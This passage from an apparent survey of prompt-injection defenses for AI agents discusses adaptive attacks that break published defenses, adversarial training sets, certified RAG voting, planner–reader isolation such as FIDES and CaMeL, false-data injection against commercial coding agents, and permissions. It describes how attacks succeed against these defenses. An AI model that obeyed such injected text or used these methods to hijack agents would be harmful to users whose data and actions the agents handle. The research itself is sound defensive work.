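|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 100% | 100% |
| Resume screening | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 70% | 40% |
| Code review | 87% | 71% |

The paper's comparison of defenses lists undefended rates of 97% for email and 94% for code review, which match its results for a different model, Qwen3-8B. Using those figures as the baseline would overstate how well the training worked.

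Length can't fully explain the gap between the short and long benchmarks, because the tasks and the attacker's goals also differ. The attack wording may differ too. According to the text, the comparison uses the combination of short tricks, but the long-document average of 78% matches the results for claimed authority.

The paper review experiment described earlier is a more direct test, because only the amount of text changed. The attack on Meta SecAlign 8B never succeeded with the abstract alone, but succeeded 2% of the time with two more sections and 78% with the full paper, though the main results give 100% for full papers. With 100 papers per condition, a rise this large can't be chance, so added text weakens this model's defense. Liu and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for the 70B version. Delimiters, reminders and repeated requests failed at every length, and the attack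 succeeded against them at least 90% of the time even with abstracts alone.

Phan and colleagues tested labels on larger models with their matched short and long contexts. These are the averages over five fixed attacks on Llama-3.1-70B:

| Defense | Short contexts | Long contexts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 76% |
| Reminder | 43% | 81% |
| Warning about malicious content | 51% | 80% |
| Delimiters | 57% | 58% |
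| Request repeated afterward | 29% | 25% |

They attribute the failure of reminders to dilution in longer contexts, but position could also explain it. The reminder comes before the data, so a long document separates it from the model's answer, while the repeated request comes after the data and stays close to the answer. Putting the reminder at the end would help distinguish between the two explanations.

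The drop in protection also appeared on only one of the three models. With a reminder, attacks on Qwen3-30B succeeded about 71% of the time in both short and long contexts, and attacks on Llama-3.2-3B succeeded slightly less often in long contexts than in short ones. Reminders had done little to protect either model in short contexts, so there was little protection to lose.

Repeating the request held up better on average, but how well it worked depended heavily on the wording of the attack. In long contexts, the plainest attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B 4% of the time and the most elaborate one 69%. An attack written to defeat the relevance filter described earlier also got past the repeated request in 16% of short contexts and 40% of long ones.

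### Attackers who respond to the defense

Fixed attacks test how a defense handles text written without knowledge of that defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defenses against attackers who could adapt to each one and use large amounts of computation. The defenses included labels, trained models, detectors and methods that rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. Two of the 12 mainly target jailbreaks rather than injections.

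Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had usually reported rates near zero. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and repeated requests, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant detector, PIGuard, let 71% of attacks through.

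People did better than the automated methods. In a competition with more than 500 participants, they found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on repeated requests. On a selected set of scenarios, participants as a group succeeded in all of them, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that small, fixed test sets create a false sense of security and that "empirical evaluations cannot prove that a defense is robust". They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

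The rise from 2% to 96% partly reflects a change in what the rate measures. A fixed test tries a given text once, whereas an adaptive test counts a case as broken if the attacker eventually finds something that works. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, 150 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. The 96% is therefore what a determined attacker with a copy of the system could achieve, not the chance that a stranger's first email succeeds.

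The results of adaptive tests also depend on the attacker's strength. He et al. gave two automated attackers up to about 250 attempts at each of 40 AgentDojo cases. The better attacker succeeded in five cases (12.5%) against Meta SecAlign 8B and seven (17.5%) against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B. Both attackers relied on a small 4-billion-parameter model. A low success rate may mean that the defense is good, that the attacker is weak, or that the agent is too limited to carry out the attacker's task.

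### More training attacks or more kinds of attack

Developers can also collect successful attacks on their own agent and train it to resist them. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a Help Net Security article about *PIPETTE*, Zorz (November 2026) reported that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. *PIPETTE* compares collections from two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith.

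PISmith hijacked Qwen3-4B in 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33% and collected 4,282. He et al. trained the model on each collection, then tested it with three attack methods it had not seen. They repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B and with two kinds of training. In supervised training, the agent copies recorded safe actions. In reinforcement learning, it acts by itself and receives a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without doing the attacker's, and 0 otherwise.

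The table shows how many of 40 cases were hijacked under whichever of the three attack methods worked best. The last column is for a collection from the researchers' own tool, which rewards variety.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
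| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four rows, but two of those differences are only one or two cases. The largest, 19 against 11, could be chance (p ≈ 0.1, treating the two sets of results as independent). "Easier to hijack" also means easier than the other trained agent, not easier than the agent before training. Zorz notes that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

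The PIPETTE collections were the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama-3.1-8B, and training on them led to the fewest hijacks in every row, so more training attacks don't make an agent weaker in general. He and colleagues think the two older tools kept finding the same few strategies in new wording, so thousands of examples taught the agent to resist only a few kinds of attack. They checked this by measuring how well the strategies in each collection explained a set of unseen attacks. This measure stopped improving early for the older tools but kept rising for PIPETTE. The collections also differ in size and in how the researchers sampled them, so variety may not be the only cause.

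Training that lowers hijack counts can also make agents worse at ordinary tasks. Supervised training on the two older collections cut the share of clean tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40% to about 16%. Reinforcement learning reduced completion less, but its reward is flawed because an agent that ignores the attack and then gives up gets the same 0 as one that obeys the attacker. The full PIPETTE method adds feedback on individual tokens and trains the agent to check that each planned tool call serves the user's request. With it, both models completed slightly more clean tasks than before training.

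### Lower rates without a bound

Training can still help. The full PIPETTE method cut the success rate of the better automated attacker from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Both models completed about as many clean tasks as before. Recent frontier models are also much harder to hijack than their predecessors, as Guo and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 showed. Developers now train models against injections, but newer models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

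OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to rank instructions by source, yet the attacker still hijacked it in 37 of the 40 cases before the additional training. The gains from PIPETTE may shrink against stronger attackers, because its training attacks target the original agent and don't change as the agent improves. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, only training with continually updated attacks has given meaningful robustness.

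A low hijacking rate isn't a guarantee, because the training objectives reward good behavior on average over the training examples. The loss can be close to zero even if some untested text still hijacks the model. Testing can't provide a guarantee either. The weaker automated attacker never hijacked the PIPETTE version of Llama-3.1-8B in 40 cases, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, and this bound applies only to that attacker on similar tasks.

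## Keeping untrusted text away from the part that acts

Training makes a model less likely to obey planted text, but it sets no limit on what a well-worded attack can achieve. Developers can also design the software so that untrusted text cannot affect certain decisions, however it is worded. Researchers have proved guarantees for several such designs, but each guarantee covers only some kinds of harm, and agents built this way often complete fewer tasks.

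### A guarantee based on the attacker's share

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee that depends on how many retrieved passages an attacker controls. Its defense, RobustRAG, splits the passages into groups, has the model answer the question from each group separately, and combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer from its own group.

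The simplest case is a multiple-choice question decided by majority vote, with one passage per group. Suppose a search returns k passages and the attacker controls at most k′ of them. The other k − k′ passages cast honest votes, and the attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. The winner therefore stays the same, whatever the attacker writes, if

(honest votes for the winner) − (honest votes for the runner-up) > k′.

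If an attacker controls three of ten passages, seven honest votes remain. A 6 to 1 split among those seven is safe because the attacker's three votes can raise the runner-up only to 4, but with a 5 to 2 split the attacker can force a tie.

Larger groups usually give better answers because the model has more to read for each one, but they leave fewer answers to count. In groups of two, the same ten passages give five answers. If the three bad passages fall into different groups, they corrupt three of the five answers, and the attacker controls the majority despite having written only 30% of the passages. The table shows the worst case for ten passages.

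| Passages per group | Answers | Answers one bad passage can corrupt | Answers three bad passages can corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is an ordinary prompt that contains all the passages, where a single bad one may be enough. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured this on a small fact-checking system without isolation. The system was fooled 0.4% of the time with no false passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. These attacks planted false facts, not instructions, so the results fit the earlier expectation that the attacker's share matters more for wrong answers than for hijacked actions.

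Written answers are harder to count because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. RobustRAG can extract the keywords from each answer, count each keyword once per answer, and ask the model to answer again using only the frequent keywords. In the tests on short answers, a keyword had to appear in at least 20% of the answers or in three of them, whichever was fewer. If all ten passages yield an answer, the threshold is two, so one bad passage can't introduce a keyword on its own. If only five do, the threshold falls to one, which a single bad passage can meet.

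Xiang and colleagues tested a defense on lists of ten passages, one of them bad, using 100 questions per dataset. They could certify that no text in the bad passage could make the answer wrong for 69–71% of the multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of the short-answer questions. Real prompt injections on the short-answer questions succeeded 66–97% of the time without the defense and 5–15% with it. When five of the ten passages were bad, the certified rate fell to zero.

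The defense lowered accuracy on clean questions by at most 7 percentage points, and putting passages in groups of three removed that loss. Although the defense makes ten model calls, answers took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long because each call reads just one passage.

RobustRAG's certificate assumes a fixed number of bad passages, regardless of who wrote them. It doesn't cover an attacker who fills half the list with planted pages, and RobustRAG does nothing to stop a search engine from returning those pages. Computing the certificate also requires the correct answer and a clean set of passages, so it measures robustness on a test set, and users can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe.

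Later defenses change the method but still depend on limits of this kind. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) accounts for each document's rank or reliability, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines small subsets of the retrieved texts, and in its default tests the attacker controls only one text in eight.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, prove that their filter passes on only honest documents if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned and a separate model's internal representations clearly distinguish the poisoned ones from the honest ones. A developer can't check the second condition for a live question without already knowing which documents are poisoned.

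Voting works when several sources address the same question. An agent answering a single email has no other emails to check it against, so agents need a different kind of isolation.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Many isolation designs for agents build on the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in April 2023. It divides the work between two models. A planner chooses the tool calls, and a reader processes untrusted text but has no tools. A typical task has four steps:

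1. The planner receives the developer's instructions and the user's request, and picks a tool call.
2. The software runs the tool and stores the result in a variable. The planner gets only the variable's name.
3. If the task requires understanding the text, the planner gives the reader a question and the name of the variable. The software stores the reader's answer in another variable.
4. The planner picks the next tool call and names the variable to use in it. The software inserts the contents just before the call runs.

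Planted text can still mislead the reader, but the reader can't send an email or delete a file. The planner never processes the text, so the text can't change which tools the planner calls or stay in its context and influence later steps.

According to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 system CaMeL extends this pattern with rules about what an agent may do with each piece of data.

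### Labels that record where data came from

To apply such rules, the software has to track where each piece of data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a planner built at Microsoft that attaches two labels to data. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Ordinary code stores and checks these labels, whereas the labels discussed in the previous section are text that a model has to interpret.

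When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people allowed to read both pieces can read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carl can read one email, and Ben, Carl and Dana can read another, only Ben and Carl can read a summary of both.

The software checks the labels before each tool call. One rule allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who are permitted to read it. Developers can also set rules for individual parts of a call. For example, they can require that the recipient of a message come from a trusted source but allow untrusted text in the body.

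FIDES hides a tool result from the planner only if reading it would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential. The planner can still read trusted results directly, which helps it decide what to do next.

### An email task in FIDES

Costa and colleagues describe a task in which the user asks the agent to summarize the top three emails and send the summary to them on Slack. The planner first calls the email tool, and the software stores the three emails in a variable. The planner then calls the reader to summarize them, and the software stores the summary in a second variable. Finally, the planner calls the Slack tool with the user as the recipient and the second variable as the message.

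Suppose an attacker wrote one of the emails. The planner chose all three calls and the recipient using only the user's request, so the attacker can't add a call, redirect the message or have a file deleted. But the attacker can mislead the reader, which writes the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the summary empty. An email could also make the reader omit or misreport another message.

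In the mailbox attack described earlier, the assistant marked a deadline email as read and left it out of the summary. FIDES would prevent the first harm, because the planner would have no reason to mark anything as read. It would not prevent the omission, so the user could still miss the deadline.

A stricter rule could require the message itself to be trusted, but any summary of outside emails is untrusted, so this rule would block the task the user asked for.

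### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

The planner could choose every step of the summary task in advance. It can't do this when the user asks it to check the emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner has to learn something about the emails before it can decide whether to create the event.

FIDES handles this by restricting the form of the answer. The planner has the reader check for a meeting request, and the software accepts only yes or no as the answer. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The attacker can cause or prevent the event and choose its details, but can't make the planner do anything else.

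If the reader can return only N different answers, the attacker can steer the planner into at most N different plans, by the counting argument in the theory section. A yes-or-no answer allows two plans, and an honest email could have led to either. Restricting the answers limits what reaches the planner, but not how much the attacker can write.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents on this principle. The agents' readers can return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. The researchers also capped the length of lists, since a long enough list of numbers could encode a message. The table shows how the agents performed with and without the restriction.

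| Agent | Utility, unrestricted | Utility, restricted | ASR, unrestricted | ASR, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Software bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

For the shopping agent, the reader reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is, so a review can affect the agent in only 121 ways. The calendar agent needs only a list of possible meeting times. Bug reports are harder to reduce to numbers and fixed choices. The reader passes on the type of bug and the files and lines that may be involved, but this leaves out much of the useful explanation, and the agent fixed far fewer bugs.

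The attacker's share matters again in the shopping agent, which uses the median score of a product's reviews. If a product has nine reviews, one fake review can shift the median only slightly, but five can determine it. Jacob and colleagues say their method does not prevent manipulation through false information. They treat such attacks as separate from prompt injection, so the zeros in the table don't cover them.

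AgentSys, from Wen and colleagues, is less strict. The main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address, before a separate worker reads the tool's output. The worker can return only a structured record, but the record's fields may contain text, so an attacker could still put an instruction in a name field. Allowing text lets AgentSys handle more kinds of tasks, but it gives up the guarantee.

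### What isolation costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After reviewing the results by hand, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. Those 21 succeeded because the planner can choose to read an untrusted variable, and only the rules stop it from acting on what it reads.

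AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the rules on. Costa and colleagues excluded cases in which the software blocked the harmful call, the rules allowed the action, or the attack only changed text. Excluding changed text is consistent with FIDES's guarantees, but a user who receives a false summary might still consider the attack a success.

The next table shows how many user tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

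| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

On average across the four suites, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without rules and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with the rules, so it recovered only a small part of the loss. A better planner, OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

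Some of the failures are unavoidable under these rules. Many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as the landlord's notice about a rent change. The file is untrusted, so the software blocks the payment even when the notice is genuine. By Costa and colleagues' count, 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks need a plan that depends on what the agent reads, compared with 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Restricted answers, such as yes or no, might have allowed some of these tasks, but the version they tested did not include them.

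Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with Progent and other systems on AgentDojo, using the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Progent checks each tool call against a set of permissions but does not isolate untrusted text.

| Defense | Utility, no attack | ASR | Tokens, relative to no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.7% | 1 |
| Progent | 63.4% | 7.2% | 3.2 |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% | 4.0 |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% | 7.4 |

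AgentSys kept its utility, while CaMeL lost more than half. These results come from the AgentSys paper, which reports its own tests of the competing systems, so they may favor AgentSys. Besides isolation, AgentSys uses a model to check the worker's riskier tool calls. If that model rejects a call, another model removes suspicious text and the worker tries again. With isolation alone, the attack success rate was 2.2% and utility was 56.1%. With the checks but no isolation, the attack success rate was 8.6%.

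An automated attacker that kept revising its text raised the attack success rate against AgentSys to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks. Those rates are still low, but Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses they tested with stronger attacks. A more capable attacker might also do better against AgentSys, because text still reaches its main agent.

Isolation also requires more planning by developers or the agent. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to choose the fields for their bug-fixing agent, and Wen and colleagues note that an agent exploring an unfamiliar problem may not know in advance which fields it needs. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that isolation is effective but adds complexity and makes it harder for agents to combine information from different sources.

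### False data without instructions

An attacker can sometimes make an agent act as they want by giving it false information instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies one form of this. An email tool returns both facts from the email service, such as the sender's address, and text that the sender wrote. In these attacks, a stranger writes text so that the model mistakes part of it for facts from the service. The agent then continues with the user's task using false data.

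For example, a user might ask a coding agent to apply a fix suggested by a project's maintainer. If the agent mistakes a stranger's comment for the maintainer's, it may run the stranger's code. Choi and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on several commercial coding and browsing agents. They told the developers before submitting the paper, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the problems.

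They also added 108 false-data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent built on GPT-5.2. With no added defense, the benchmark's ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the false-data attacks 49.1%. So a model that almost never obeys planted instructions can still be easy to mislead with false data. The table shows how several defenses affected the false-data attacks.

| Defense | ASR |
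|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Detector that screens tool outputs | 50.0% |
| Model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan fixed in advance (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Unpredictable codes added to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, planner and reader only | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, with normal tracking | 23.1% |
| Permissions for each tool call (Progent) | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, with strict tracking | 0% |

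The detector caught about a third of the ordinary injections but none of the 108 false-data attacks, because it looks for planted instructions and those attacks contained none. Fixing the plan in advance helped only a little because the attacker doesn't need to change the plan. If the user asks the agent to pay the amount on an invoice, the attacker only needs to falsify the amount.

Separating the planner from the reader halved the success rate. The remaining attacks worked because the reader extracted a false value and the planner passed it to a tool, the same weakness that lets an attacker corrupt the summary in FIDES. CaMeL's normal tracking should have caught more of them, but the program lost the labels when the reader extracted a value. Choi and colleagues reported this as a bug, which a proof about CaMeL's design cannot rule out.

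Strict tracking stopped every attack but reduced utility from 86.5% to 36.5%. The codes in field names kept utility at 83.3% but didn't stop attacks that added a false entry to a list, such as an extra transaction in a history the agent had to total.

Tracking attaches a label to each value showing who could have written it, which can stop a stranger from posing as a maintainer. Even when the labels are correct, the data can be false, because a real maintainer can make a mistake or a real supplier can send a false invoice.

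### Permissions, confirmation and private data

Developers can reduce the remaining risk by giving an agent fewer permissions. In one simple version, the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and the software removes the rest. In Costa and colleagues' tests, this cut successful injections from 152 to 20. This method can't help when the attacker's goal needs the same tool as the user's task, such as when both require sending a message.

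Permissions can also restrict the details of a call, such as which accounts an agent may pay, as Progent does. With Progent, the false-data attacks succeeded 22.2% of the time, and utility fell only from 86.5% to 81.4%. The attacks that failed were those in which a rule covered the falsified value. Choi and colleagues point out that writing such rules for every tool takes a lot of work, and that no practical method yet generates precise rules automatically with high accuracy.

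Asking the user to confirm risky actions moves the decision to a person, who may have no better information than the agent. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked asked for approval before running a command, but their explanation repeated the false claim that the fix came from a maintainer, so the request looked legitimate. In the AgentDojo tests, the model that checks actions sent 14 of the 108 attacks to a person for review and gave the right reason for only one. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which users approve actions without checking them.

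Confirmation is more useful if the software shows facts that the agent can't alter. For example, a payment screen could take the account number and the owner's name directly from the bank instead of from the agent's explanation. This would help the user notice a wrong recipient, though not an inflated amount on an otherwise genuine bill.

Another option is to keep private data out of any channel that an outsider can read. The confidentiality rule in FIDES does this by comparing who may read the data with who would receive it. On its own, the rule doesn't stop an attacker from hijacking the agent, but it does stop the hijacked agent from emailing a private file to a stranger. It doesn't prevent deletion, unwanted purchases or false summaries.

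An agent's choices can also leak information. If an agent visits a public website only when a private email contains a certain word, the site's owner can learn whether the word was there, even though the agent sent no part of the email. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues argue that a rule strict enough to prevent it would essentially ban any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private.

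Developers also have to decide what counts as sending data. By default, FIDES checks tool calls but treats the answer shown to the user as harmless. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, however, company data leaked through a link or image in the answer. A product that displays links and loads images automatically would have to apply the confidentiality rule to its answers too, which FIDES allows.
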